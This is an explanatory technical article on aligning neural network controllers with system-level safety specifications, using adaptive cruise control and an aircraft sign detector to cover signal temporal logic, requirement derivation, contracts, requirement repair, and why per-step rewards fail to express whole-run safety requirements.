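# Aligning neural network controllers with system-level safety specifications in cyber-physical systems

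## What a neural controller is and what its system is required to do

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that software controls. Sensors measure the process, a program computes a command from the measurements, and actuators carry out the command. Cars, aircraft, medical devices and power plants all contain such systems. Traditionally the program is a control law that engineers design by hand, but they increasingly use a neural network instead, which is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training algorithm sets. Training optimizes a quantity that is easy to compute, such as a reward at every step or closeness to an expert's commands. The people responsible for the system need it to meet safety requirements, for example that a car never comes too close to the one in front. Research on aligning neural controllers with system-level safety specifications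 addresses the difference between what training optimizes and what these requirements demand.

Networks have become attractive for this job because they can cope with complicated surroundings and do not need an explicit physical model. However, Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, assembled nine industrial control systems, trained neural replacements for their controllers, and found that the replacements did not consistently beat the originals. In several cases the networks had trouble balancing multiple requirements.

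### The closed loop, in a car that follows another car

Engineers call the physical process the plant and the program that commands it the controller. A neural controller is a neural network that does the controller's job. Adaptive cruise control is a simple example. The plant is the ego car, which drives behind a lead car. The system should hold the speed the driver sets while the road ahead is clear and fall back when the lead car is too close. The controller receives both cars' speeds and the gap between them, and it outputs one number, the ego car's acceleration. The lead car's driving is an outside influence that the controller cannot change.

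The figures that researchers use for this example come from *Adaptive Cruise Control System Using Model Predictive Control*, a demonstration by MathWorks, the company that makes the simulation software Simulink. The set speed is 30 m/s (108 km/h). The safe distance is 10 m plus 1.4 times the ego car's speed in m/s. At the start, the ego car drives at 20 m/s, for which the safe distance is 38 m, and the lead car is 40 m ahead. The controller issues a new command every 0.1 s and may command any acceleration from −3 m/s² (braking) to 2 m/s². In the model, the car's actual acceleration lags the command with a time constant of 0.5 s.

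The controller's command changes the car's speed, the speed changes the gap, and the gap is part of the next measurement. Plant and controller running together in this way form a closed loop. Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, write it as three equations:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), t)

y(t) = h(x(t), t)

u(t) = κ(r(t), y(t), t)

Here x is the state of the plant, y the measurement, r the reference value (the set speed, for instance) and u the command. The function f is the physics, h is the sensor, and κ is the controller. In the cruise control, x holds the positions and speeds of the cars, and f depends on time to account for the lead car's driving. A neural controller replaces only κ. Each of its layers multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function, and the last layer outputs the acceleration.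 These networks can be tiny. *SpectAcle* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used two for cruise control, each with three hidden layers, one with 200 weights and the other with 450. Such a network issues 500 commands in 50 seconds, and each command after the first depends on how the earlier ones affected the car.

### Two ways to train the network

In reinforcement learning, the network learns by trial and error, usually in simulation. A designer writes a reward, a formula that gives a number after every step, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the total over a run. The network is called the policy, the rule that turns measurements into commands. Later rewards usually count for less. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ to the power k, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a reward ten seconds away keeps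 about 37 per cent of its value, and one fifty seconds away keeps less than 1 per cent.

MathWorks' *Train DDPG Agent for Adaptive Cruise Control* applies this to the same two cars. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) is an algorithm that trains a pair of networks. The actor is the policy and outputs the acceleration. The critic estimates the discounted total that will follow if the car takes a given acceleration in a given situation, and training shifts the actor towards accelerations that the critic rates more highly. Random noise on the commands ensures that the actor tries new ones. The reward at step t is

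r(t) = −(0.1 e(t)² + u(t−1)²) + M(t)

where e is the difference between a reference speed and the ego car's speed, u(t−1) is the previous command, and M is a bonus of 1 whenever the ego car is within 0.5 m/s of the reference. The gap to the lead car does not appear. It acts only through the reference speed, which is the driver's 30 m/s while the gap exceeds the safe distance, and the lower of 30 m/s and the lead car's speed when the gap is shorter. The gap is not among the actor's inputs either: in this version they are the speed error, its accumulated value and the ego car's speed. Training lasts 500 simulated drives of up to 60 seconds, and a drive ends early if the gap shrinks below zero, which is to say in a crash.

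Song and colleagues chose a different reward for their own cruise-control network, with an explicit penalty for breaking the safe distance and a term for closeness to the target speed.

The second method is imitation, which needs a controller that already works. For cruise control, the original MathWorks demonstration provides one. It uses model predictive control, which at every step predicts the motion of both cars over a short horizon and solves an optimisation problem to pick the acceleration. Lyu and colleagues generated 10,000 random driving patterns for the lead car, with accelerations between −1 and 1 m/s², simulated the system with this controller on each, and recorded the controller's inputs and commands. They then trained a network to predict the command from the inputs, minimising the mean squared error, and replaced the original controller with the network. The final errors were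 0.0032 for the smaller network and 0.0075 for the larger. If these were calculated from commands in m/s², the networks typically missed the original command by less than 0.1 m/s².

In this experiment, the researchers adjusted the thresholds in the safety requirement until the conventional controller, which served as the teacher, met it on every training pattern.

### Writing the requirement in signal temporal logic

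A computer cannot check the requirement "keep a safe distance" because it doesn't specify what distance is safe, how long the car must maintain it, or whether a brief lapse counts as a violation. Safety engineers set the content of such requirements through a risk analysis, and researchers on cyber-physical systems commonly express them in signal temporal logic (STL). *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) credits Maler and Nickovic with introducing STL in 2004.

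An STL formula describes signals, that is, quantities that vary over time, such as the gap or the speed. Its smallest parts are atomic conditions, which compare some function of the signals with a threshold: "the speed is at most 30 m/s" is one. "Not", "and" and "or" combine conditions in the usual way. What ordinary logic lacks are the operators for time. "Always A" over an interval means that A holds at every moment of it, and "eventually A" means that A holds at one moment of it at least. (There is also "until", for conditions that must last up to some event. The cruise-control requirements do not need it.)

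A yes or no is often too little to work with. A run that kept the safe distance by 20 m and a run that kept it by 2 cm both pass, though an engineer would regard them very differently. Fainekos and Pappas therefore proposed scoring a run by its distance from breaking the formula, and Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, developed scores of this kind further. The score goes by the name of robustness. A program computes it from the inside of the formula outwards:

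| Formula | Holds at time t if | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|---|
| f ≥ 0 | f(t) is at least 0 | the value f(t) |
| not A | A does not hold at t | the score of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | both hold at t | the smaller of the two scores |
| A or B | at least one holds at t | the larger of the two scores |
| always A, from a to b seconds ahead | A holds at every moment from t+a to t+b | the smallest score of A in that interval |
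| eventually A, from a to b seconds ahead | A holds at some moment from t+a to t+b | the largest score of A in that interval |

A positive score means the run satisfies the formula, and a negative score means the run violates it. The size of the score gives the margin. A score of zero is inconclusive (*Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic*, 2026). Testing and monitoring mostly use this definition of robustness, though others exist.

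For the cruise control, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Search-Based Repair of DNN Controllers of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, state the following specification, which also appears in their later work. With d for the gap in metres and v for the ego car's speed in m/s:

always, from 0 to 50 seconds: d ≥ 10 + 1.4 v and v ≤ 30

Suppose that the ego car drives at a steady 25 m/s. The required gap is then 10 + 1.4 × 25 = 45 m, and the speed is 5 m/s below its limit. Take three moments of the run, at which the gap is 60, 50 and 44 m:

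| Gap (m) | Gap minus 45 | 30 minus speed | Score at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 44 | −1 | 5 | −1 |

The "and" takes the smaller margin in each row, and the "always" takes the smallest score in the last column. If these are the worst moments of the run, the run scores −1 and fails because the car was one metre too close at some point.

The formula compares metres with metres per second. At a gap of 60 m, the speed condition sets the score at 5. If the engineers had written the speed in km/h, the speed margin would be 18 and the score would be 15. Changing the units cannot turn a pass into a fail, but it can change which condition sets the score. The score also does not depend on how long a violation lasts. A car that is one metre too close gets −1 whether it stays there for a tenth of a second or twenty seconds.

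"Eventually" is useful where a short lapse is tolerable. Lyu and colleagues use a second requirement for the same car: during the first 45 seconds, whenever the gap is below 12 + 1.4 v, it must return to at least that value within 5 seconds. At 25 m/s the threshold is 47 m. If the car in the table recovers from 44 m to 48 m within five seconds and settles there, the run scores +1 on this formula but still −1 on the stricter one. Whether the same run passes therefore depends on which requirement the engineers meant.

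### The gap between objective and specification

Training optimises the controller-level objective, such as the discounted sum of rewards in reinforcement learning or the mean squared error in imitation. The system-level specification is a requirement on the behaviour of the whole closed loop over time, such as the STL formula above. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) points out that a specification for a network by itself usually concerns the network's outputs, whereas a specification for a control system concerns the states of the plant, which depend on the physics as much as on the network. The gap between objective and specification consists of the cases in which a controller does well on the objective but its closed loop violates the specification.

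Such a case is easy to construct with the MathWorks reward. In the failing moment from the table, the ego car is driving at 25 m/s, 44 m behind the lead car. Because the gap is below the safe distance, the reference speed is the lead car's speed. If the lead car is also driving at 25 m/s, the speed error is zero. If the previous command was also zero, the reward for this step is 1, the highest value the formula can produce, and it stays at 1 while the car keeps following one metre too close.

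Something similar happens in MathWorks's published demonstration, which simulates the trained network with the lead car starting 80 m ahead. MathWorks reports that after 30 seconds the gap is shorter than the safe distance, and the ego car then slows to the lead car's speed. That drive fails the running specification. But the demonstration treats the safe distance as the point at which the car changes its target speed, not as a limit it must never cross. The network does what it was rewarded for, so it would be unfair to call it defective. Some of the training drives even begin in violation of the specification, which requires a gap of 38 m at the initial speed of 20 m/s, because the starting gap varies from 31 to 90 m.

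A controller that scores well on its objective can also behave safely. The imitation networks of Lyu and colleagues passed all of the first 100 random tests the researchers ran. But safety depends on the whole control loop, so a controller that is safe with one plant may not be safe with another. *NNV* (2020), which presents a software tool for verifying neural networks, describes a cruise-control network trained on a linear model of the car. The network worked quite well with that model, but when the researchers tested the same network with a non-linear model, the tool returned "unsafe" in every case they tried.

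Lyu and colleagues stress that a control command, unlike a picture used to train an image classifier, has no correct label. Nobody can tell from one acceleration whether it is correct, only whether the run it leads to meets the specification. A controller therefore can't be repaired the way image classifiers are, by marking wrong outputs and training the network to avoid them. Suppose that both cars drive at 25 m/s with a gap of 50 m, and that the controller commands zero acceleration for one second. (The example ignores the lag between command and response.) If the lead car holds its speed, the controller can go on commanding zero for the full 50 seconds and the run scores 5. If the lead car instead brakes at 1 m/s² for ten seconds, a controller that keeps commanding zero breaks the specification after 3.2 seconds and collides after ten. Even then, the first second of zeros is not the mistake,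 because a controller that brakes at 1 m/s² from that point until it matches the lead car's new speed always has at least 4.5 m to spare and passes.

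## Writing the system requirement and deriving the network's share of it

Before safety engineers can write a formula like the one for the cruise control, they have to work out what can go wrong, how bad it would be and in which conditions the system has to cope. They then have to decide how much of the formula each component, including the neural network, is responsible for. Mistakes at this stage are serious because training, testing, repair and proof all rely on the formula being right.

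### From a hazard to a formula

Two standards apply to this work in the car industry. ISO 26262 covers faults in hardware and software, while ISO 21448 covers systems that have no fault but perform too poorly for the situation, or that people misuse. A neural controller that runs exactly as trained but follows the car ahead too closely falls under ISO 21448.

The steps are much the same under both, and *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (Balu, Geissler et al., 2025) describes them. Engineers define the system, its boundaries and its surroundings, then look for hazardous events. They rate each event by its severity, how often the situation arises and how well the people involved could still prevent harm. Together, these ratings give an integrity level, which determines how rigorous development must be. Engineers set a safety goal for every hazardous event.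 If they merge similar goals, the merged goal takes the highest integrity level among them. They write requirements for the whole system from these goals, then use those requirements to write the ones for its components.

For the cruise control, one hazardous event is that traffic slows on a motorway and the car brakes too late. The safety goal might be that the cruise control never brings the car dangerously close to the vehicle ahead. This goal contains no numbers. Fink and colleagues describe a handover in which a safety engineer states the goal, a control engineer turns it into limits on physical quantities, and a specialist in formal methods writes the limits as a formula. They add that the three often misunderstand each other, because terms from control theory, safety engineering and logic don't correspond exactly, and that the team usually has to repeat the process several times.

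The control engineer's safe distance of 10 m plus 1.4 v can be justified physically only with an assumption about how hard the lead car brakes. The factor 1.4 is a time in seconds. If both cars drive at the same speed and brake equally hard, the gap shrinks only by the distance the ego car covers before its brakes act, so the formula allows a delay of 1.4 seconds and still leaves 10 m when both cars have stopped. But the ego car's controller can brake at no more than 3 m/s². From 25 m/s it needs 104 m to stop, while a lead car that brakes at 8 m/s², as cars can in an emergency on a dry road, stops within 39 m. The ego car would need a gap of at least 65 m, but the formula gives 45 m at that speed, so the cars collide. Even without any delay, 45 m is enough only if the lead car brakes at no more than about 5.3 m/s².

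### Stating what the environment must do

Zave and Michael Jackson gave such assumptions their own place in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary that follows their paper, defines the machine as the computer-based system that the project will build, and the environment as the part of the real world relevant to the project. A requirement is something people want to be true of the environment. A domain property is something that is true of the environment whatever the machine does. A specification states what the machine must do. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, write the relation between them as

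D, S ⊨ R

which means that if the domain properties D hold and the machine meets the specification S, the requirement R follows.

In this vocabulary, the STL formula for the cruise control is a requirement because it concerns the cars' actual gap and speed, although control researchers call it a specification. S would be a rule about which acceleration to command for given measurements. D includes assumptions about the half-second lag between command and acceleration, the accuracy of the sensors and the limits on the lead car's behavior. If any of these assumptions is false, the car can violate R even when the controller meets S.

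Suppose the ego car is driving at 25 m/s and another car cuts in 20 m ahead. The formula requires 45 m, so the score drops to −25 and the run fails, whatever the network did before or does afterwards. Bennaceur and colleagues distinguish three responses to a failure, and the cut-in shows how much they differ.

Engineers can change the machine, which is useless here.

Engineers can change the requirement. Lyu and colleagues' more tolerant formula gives the car five seconds to get back to a gap of 12 + 1.4 v. If the intruding car holds 25 m/s and the ego car brakes at 3 m/s², the ego car reaches that gap after about 3.5 seconds, including the lag. The five-second limit therefore lets a good controller pass but fails a slow one, as a test should.

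Or they can revise the domain properties and state that the requirement applies only where nobody cuts in closer than the safe distance. Together, such statements make up the operating conditions, which the car and aviation industries call the operational design domain. For the cruise control, they would cover the lead car's braking, cut-ins, the road's slope and grip, and the weather in which the sensors work. The driving patterns that Lyu and colleagues generated for their imitation networks are a narrow condition of this kind, since the lead car never accelerates or brakes at more than 1 m/s². If the operating conditions leave out cut-ins, the driver or another system has to deal with them, and somebody has to check that they can.

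STL allows the assumption to be part of the formula, as in "if no car ever cuts in too closely, then the gap is always long enough", but the resulting score can be misleading. "If A then G" is the same as "not A, or G", so its score is the larger of G's score and A's score with the sign reversed. In the run with the cut-in, A scores −25, so the whole formula scores +25. A closer cut-in would score higher still. An algorithm that used this score to compare controllers would get no information about how the car behaved after the cut-in.

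Bennaceur and colleagues test an automated braking system in a driving simulator, using an evolutionary algorithm to compose scenarios from a grammar of pedestrians, behaviours and weather. They count a run as a failure only if it violates the requirement and a separate check confirms that the scenario lies within the operating conditions. The search found cases where the system failed to brake for children, for pedestrians crossing from left to right, and in bad weather. They treat extreme fog as evidence that the engineers had not stated the operating conditions precisely enough. Deciding which failures to treat this way takes judgement, because a team that is free to redraw the conditions after each failure can exclude every failure. Bennaceur and colleagues also acknowledge that the search covers only the factors in the grammar.

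### Dividing the requirement among the components

Goal refinement is the simplest way to split a requirement. Engineers break a goal into smaller ones until a single component is responsible for each. In the braking example, they split the goal that pedestrians can cross safely into "always detect the crossing" for the perception component and "always brake if there is a crossing" for the braking component. This split relies on the domain property that the crossing is visible. Engineers also look for obstacles to every goal, which are conditions that would prevent the goal from being met.

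A contract makes such a split precise. It has the form "if the inputs satisfy A, the outputs satisfy G", where A is the assumption and G the guarantee, hence the name assume-guarantee contract. Researchers have used contracts of this form in safety arguments for pedestrian detection, according to Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. The components fit together if each one's assumptions follow from the others' guarantees and the operating conditions. With made-up error bounds for the sensors, the contracts for the cruise control could look like this:

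| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | the lead car is in range and in the same lane | the measured gap is within 1 m of the true gap, the measured speed within 0.5 m/s |
| Controller | these measurement errors, the actuators' response, a lead car that brakes within the stated limit | the measured gap never falls below 11.7 m plus 1.4 times the measured speed |
| Actuators | a command between −3 and 2 m/s² | the acceleration follows with a time constant of 0.5 s |

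The 11.7 m comes from an error budget. The true gap may be 1 m shorter than the measured one, and the true speed may be 0.5 m/s higher, which adds 0.7 m to the required distance. The controller has to keep those 1.7 m in reserve. The budget also has to cover actuator lag, since a half-second lag at a closing speed of 5 m/s takes up roughly another 2.5 m. The system could still meet the requirement with a cheaper sensor that has an error of 5 m, but the controller would have to follow 4 m further back.

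### A worked case from aviation

In aviation the budget is usually a probability instead of a distance. Pai, at NASA's Ames Research Center, works through a complete example, from a safety objective for an aircraft to a pass mark for a neural network. The network detects "No Entry" signs in images from a forward-facing camera while the aircraft taxis, and the system alerts the crew to them. The pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so the safety assessment rates a failure of the alert as minor. Aviation guidance allows a minor failure once in 1,000 flight hours on average.

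A fault tree divides up this allowance. It is a diagram of how component failures combine to cause a system failure, with a probability at each point. An earlier analysis of the same system by other researchers allotted 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs, then halved it because an aircraft meets two signs on an average flight. So the learned component's probability of failing to confirm a sign must be at most 2 × 10⁻⁴, or once in 5,000 taxi operations.

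The component doesn't decide from one image. At the top taxi speed of 15.4 m/s, the pilot's reaction time of 3 s uses up 46 m and braking another 20 m. Since the system has to detect the sign from at most 85 m away, about 19 m are left for detection, or 1.2 seconds. The system examines 12 images in its detection window and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them. It misses the sign if the network fails on 7 or more. If the network misses the sign in any one image with probability p, and if the images are independent, the probability of missing the sign altogether is

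P = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. At p = 0.124 this comes to almost exactly 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai sets the requirement at p ≤ 0.1, for which P is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the budget. A network that misses one sign in ten per image sounds poor, but the voting rule turns it into a component that misses one in 20,000.

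Small changes in the derivation matter. The earlier analysis used a different distribution and derived p ≤ 0.19 with confirmation from 5 images. With 8 misses as the point of failure, the formula above gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴ for those values, twice the budget.

The weak point is the assumption that misses in different images are independent. Consecutive images from a moving camera look much alike, and a network without memory always gives the same answer to the same image. If low sun hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. In the extreme case, where the network finds the sign in either all 12 images or none, a miss rate of 0.1 per image means a miss rate of 0.1 per sign, which is 500 times the budget. Pai accepts that the images are not independent, but argues that the assumption serves only to set the requirements. He says that whoever verifies the component must use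 realistic, correlated sequences and check it against all the requirements, including the one for whole signs. This is reasonable, but it makes 0.1 a design target, which a network can meet while the component still fails its share of the safety objective.

Pai also calculates that engineers need 26,393 independent test images to check the target, so that the measured miss rate is within 0.012 of the true rate with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent. Verifying the sign-level requirement directly takes about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a miss, which gives 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 2 × 10⁻⁴. The derivation covers only missed signs, and Pai notes that the requirements are too optimistic until they also account for false alarms.

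### Why a controller's share is hard to separate

An engineer can write a requirement for the sign detector alone, because each image either contains a sign or does not, and can test it on a collection of images without an aircraft. In the cruise-control table, the sensors and actuators also have guarantees about their own outputs, but the controller's guarantee is about the gap, which is part of the plant's state. Apart from the extra 1.7 m, that guarantee is the same as the system requirement.

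Fink and colleagues distinguish static properties, which relate a network's output to its input at one moment, from properties of the feedback loop. A static property has the form "for every input in the set X, the output lies in the set Y", and it is much easier to check. For a cooling tower, researchers at CERN examined, among other properties, whether the network can ever command a fan speed in a given range. Checking this requires no model of the tower. Engineers can sometimes replace a requirement on the loop with a static one, but feedback effects, delayed consequences and instability can make this impossible.

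Suppose we replace the cruise control's system requirement with the rule "if the gap is less than 15 + 1.4 v and the ego car is faster than the lead car, brake at 3 m/s²", which a tool can check on the network alone. This rule isn't sufficient without a limit on the closing speed, which depends on what the controller did earlier. Ignoring the lag, and with a lead car at constant speed, a car that begins to brake 5 m above the safe distance stays above it only if it is closing in at less than about 9.7 m/s. The rule is also stricter than necessary. A car that is 4 m above the safe distance and closing in at 1 m/s breaks the rule if it brakes at only 1 m/s² until the speeds match, but it never violates the requirement.

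Reinforcement learning makes the overlap larger. A network trained by imitation can be compared with its teacher's command at every step, although that comparison is limited evidence of safety. A network trained by reinforcement has only a reward, which designers write in terms of gaps and speeds, the same quantities as in the system requirement. No intermediate document states what the network should output. Engineers who need one have to derive it from the requirement and a model of the car, which means solving part of the control problem by hand, and one reason for using reinforcement learning was to avoid that. In practice, the contract for such a controller tends to be a statement about the closed loop under fixed assumptions about the plant, so engineers have to establish it again for a new car or a slower brake.

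### How requirements go wrong

Requirements contain mistakes like any other engineering product. The cruise control offers an example of each of the common ones:

| Mistake | Example | How engineers can notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing exception | no allowance for a car that cuts in | some runs fail whatever the controller does |
| Formula that is trivially true | "whenever the speed exceeds 35 m/s, the gap is at least 60 m", for a car that never exceeds 31 m/s | the condition after "whenever" holds at no moment of any run |
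| Wrong threshold | a safe distance of 45 m behind a car that can brake at 8 m/s² | the score stays positive until a crash is unavoidable |
| Conflicting demands | the driver sets 30 m/s and the formula forbids more than 30 m/s | a controller that holds the set speed exactly scores 0, and the slightest overshoot fails |

The conflicting figures in the last row both come from the published example. MathWorks' reward even gives its bonus at speeds up to half a metre per second above the reference. Some conflicts are unavoidable, such as the one between emergency braking and smooth braking, and engineers have to decide which goal takes priority.

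A threshold can also be wrong because of how it was chosen. Lyu and colleagues fitted theirs to the conventional controller, which is sensible for an experiment on repairing networks because it ensures that the requirement is achievable. This would be a poor way to set a safety limit, because the threshold would describe what an existing controller does and wouldn't be based on a hazard.

### Repairing the requirement

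When a system fails its requirement, engineers normally change the system. But the requirement can be out of date, for instance because someone deliberately replaced a component and the old limits no longer apply. *Automated Repair of Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems in Simulink Requirements Tables* (Babikian, Di Sandro and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that takes a failing requirement and a set of recorded runs and searches for a similar requirement that all the runs satisfy.

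One of their examples is a car's automatic transmission. The requirement limits the engine speed to 4,650 revolutions per minute for all normal settings of throttle and brake, but in one run the engine reaches about 4,765. The program could raise the limit to 4,800, which would fit the run. A limit of 46,500 would also fit, but it would be useless. The program could instead narrow the condition, so that the limit no longer applies after the throttle has stayed above 96.3 per cent for 2.56 seconds. This fits the run too, but only because it switches the requirement off at exactly the moments when the engine is too fast.

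The program therefore scores candidates on their fit with the runs and also penalises formulas that are trivially true, compare quantities in different units (such as engine speed and throttle percentage), differ a lot from the original, or leave a needlessly wide margin. An evolutionary search starts from the failing requirement and some random ones, and mutates and recombines them over ten generations.

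Babikian and colleagues tried seven variants on six models, including a Toyota engine controller, a chain of cars that follow a leader, and a neural network from a set of Lockheed Martin benchmarks. They used the 12 of 18 requirements for which they could find violations. The most productive variant returned 972 candidates. Of these, 557 satisfied all the recorded runs, but only 267 of those were also free of trivial truths and mismatched units. Similarity to the original was the most important of the extra criteria. Removing it from one variant reduced the share of candidates that fitted the runs from 58 to 35 per cent.

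An expert then looked at the ten best candidates for each model and found between four and ten useful ones, depending on the model and the ranking. When the ranking put tightness of fit first, a useful candidate was at the top for five of the six models and in seventh place for the other. When it put similarity first, a useful candidate was at the top for four models and in fourth and sixth place for the other two.

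The standard for "useful" was low, however. It meant mainly that the formula was not a tautology and did not restrict a variable to a single value. One candidate that passed came from a requirement on engine speed for the first ten seconds of a drive, with brake torque anywhere up to 325 lb·ft. The repaired version drops the ten-second limit and applies only while the brake torque is at most 10 lb·ft. It fits the runs, but it no longer restricts the engine speed during most braking, and the procedure does not check whether anybody wanted that. The researchers also had to leave out many requirements with nested time operators, a type that includes the cruise-control rule about recovery within five seconds.

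Babikian and colleagues assume that engineers have already decided that the requirement, not the system, is wrong. For safety requirements, almost everything depends on that decision. In the cruise-control run that fails by one metre, the smallest repair is to change the 10 in the formula to 9. The run then passes, but the car is no farther from the one in front. Such a change is legitimate only if someone rechecks the hazard analysis and finds that 9 m is enough.

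### Letting a language model write the formula

Few engineers write STL fluently, so researchers have tried to have language models translate requirements from English. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RESTL*, first trained a small open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on pairs of sentences and formulas. They then improved it by reinforcement learning with four rewards: whether the formula contains all the conditions in the sentence, whether a translation back into English resembles the original, whether the length is about right, and how closely the formula matches the reference. They tested it on 2,000 sentences from each of two collections. The figures give the accuracy in per cent, which measures how far the formulas match the reference token by token (a token is a symbol or a short piece of text):

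| System | STL-DivEn | DeepSTL |
|---|---|---|
| RESTL | 68.4 | 59.9 |
| KGST, the best earlier method | 55.9 | 45.4 |
| DeepSeek | 47.9 | 25.4 |
| GPT-4 | 47.3 | 22.6 |

The measure counts matching tokens, so a formula with one wrong operator can still score highly, while a correct formula written in a different form loses points. Human judges who compared RESTL with GPT-4 on the first collection preferred RESTL in 61 per cent of cases and GPT-4 in 13.5 per cent, and called the rest a tie. The GPT-4 version dates from January 2024, and the models of 2026 are far more capable, so the last two rows are a poor guide to how a current general-purpose model would score.

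The kinds of error will probably stay relevant longer than the percentages. In 100 formulas from RESTL, Fang and colleagues counted 18 errors in numerical values, 15 in operators, 14 cases of redundant content and 6 errors in the basic conditions. The same small model without the reinforcement learning made 39 operator errors. In one of them, it translated "remains" below a value as "eventually" instead of "always". In another case, the model omitted the condition that the car is in reverse gear. Formulas with such errors look normal. With "eventually" in place of "always", any run in which the car keeps a safe distance at one moment in 50 seconds satisfies the cruise-control formula, and the run with gaps of 60, 50 and 44 m scores 5 instead of −1.

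Language models can also help earlier, when engineers derive the requirements. Balu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 58 cases from the documentation of Apollo, an open-source system for automated driving. Each case paired a component with a known weakness, such as a camera that performs badly in rain, and the model had to state what the weakness must not lead to. The answers were about equally similar to the experts' requirements whether or not the model could look up the standards and the system's documentation. With the documents, though, the answers included useful details that the similarity score didn't reflect, for example that radar or lidar could take over. GPT-3.5 also judged its own answers, so the test is weak evidence either way.

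Better translation would not solve the whole problem, since many English requirements have more than one reading. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) proposes having the language model list the possible readings in a restricted form of English that allows only one interpretation per sentence. A formal tool then finds where the readings differ and shows the engineer a concrete run that satisfies one reading and violates another. Once the engineer has chosen a reading, other tools produce the formula, check it for conflicts with the rest of the requirements and generate test cases.

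The requirement "after a cut-in, the car shall return to a safe distance within five seconds" could mean that the car has to reach that distance once, or that it has to reach it and stay there. A run in which the gap recovers after four seconds and then becomes too small again satisfies only the first reading, so an engineer can say which one she meant by judging that run, without reading any logic. Mavridou and colleagues present this way of clarifying requirements as a research idea and give no accuracy figures for it.

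## Why a reward for each step does not express a requirement on the whole run

Once the engineers have agreed on a formula, they still need a reward for the training algorithm. The MathWorks reward leaves out the gap between the cars. The engineers can subtract a penalty at every step at which the car is too close, as Song and colleagues did for their network, but a controller that maximises the new reward can still violate the requirement, even if the training algorithm works perfectly.

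### Adding up steps

Training adds up the rewards of all the steps, whereas an "always" formula in STL scores a run by its worst step. If a designer uses the safety margin in metres as the reward, a run with margins of 15, 15, 15 and −1 m has a total reward of 44, while a run with a margin of 2 m at all four steps has a total of 8. The first run has the higher total even though its negative margin at the last step violates the safety requirement.

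A penalty for each violating step avoids this mistake. If that penalty were the whole reward, a total of zero would mean that the run passed. But a parked car also gets zero, so the designer has to add a reward for driving, usually for speed or progress. More speed can then offset the penalty for a violation.

Some requirements also depend on what happened earlier in the run. Under the cruise-control rule about recovery within five seconds, a gap of 44 m may or may not be a violation, depending on how long the gap has been too short. This duration can't be determined from the current gap and speed. Researchers handle this with a reward machine, a small automaton that runs alongside the system and changes state as events occur, and they make the reward depend on the automaton's state too. For the recovery rule, the automaton could be a counter that starts when the gap becomes too short, returns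 to zero when the gap recovers, and triggers the penalty after 50 steps of a tenth of a second. The network should receive the counter as an extra input, since the best acceleration may depend on it.

### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a run has 50 steps, one per second. The reward at each step is the ego car's speed in m/s divided by 30, minus a penalty p if the car is too close. A cautious controller drives at 24 m/s, never violates the requirement and earns 50 × 24/30 = 40. A fast controller drives at 29 m/s and earns 48.3 before penalties, but it is too close in 3 steps. Its total is 48.3 − 3p, so it earns more than the cautious controller unless p is more than about 2.8.

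Now suppose that the fast controller makes this mistake in only 1 run out of 100, because the lead car rarely brakes hard. Training maximises the average over runs, which is now 48.3 − 0.03p, and the cautious controller wins only if p exceeds 278. If a share q of the runs contains the three violating steps, p has to exceed 2.78/q:

| Runs in which the fast controller violates | Penalty needed for the cautious one to win |
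|---|---|
| all | 2.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 278 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 27,800 |

The right penalty therefore depends on a probability that the designer does not know. This probability depends on how often other drivers brake hard or cut in, and on the controller, which does not exist yet when the designer writes the reward. It also changes during training, because a network that has learned to avoid the common violations commits only the rare ones.

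If the penalty is made enormous to be on the safe side, the best controller under this reward can be one that never moves. Suppose the cautious controller also gets too close at times, for three steps in 1 run out of 1,000. With a penalty of 27,800 per step, it earns an average of 40 − 0.003 × 27,800, or about −43, while a parked car earns 0.

Rare violations are also hard to learn from. If the fast controller violates the requirement in 1 run out of 100, a batch of 100 training runs has a 37 per cent chance of containing no violation. In such a batch, the fast controller scores 8.3 points higher per run, whatever the penalty. If the penalty is 278, a single run with a violation loses 834 points, about a hundred times the difference in speed reward between the two controllers.

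### A price instead of a limit

A penalty lets violations be traded for speed. With p = 278, the designer in effect accepts violations in up to 1 per cent of runs in exchange for an extra 5 m/s. If the fast controller could gain 10 m/s instead, the same penalty would make violations in up to 2 per cent of runs acceptable. A safety requirement doesn't normally permit more risk when more speed can be gained.

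Ferlez and Shoukry (2021), in *Assured Neural Network Architectures for Control and Identification of Nonlinear Systems*, point out that a meaningful safety specification is often binary, meaning that the controller either makes the system safe or does not. But machine learning optimises a cost or reward without requiring it to reach any particular level. They add that this matters even for the size of the network, because a network with too few neurons may have no weights that meet the specification. Ordinary training still returns a network in that case, and the only sign of the problem is a somewhat lower reward.

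No real system is safe in every run, and safety engineers work with probabilities, as Pai does for the aircraft's sign detector. But Pai's budget limits the probability of a failure, and that limit does not rise if the detector works faster.

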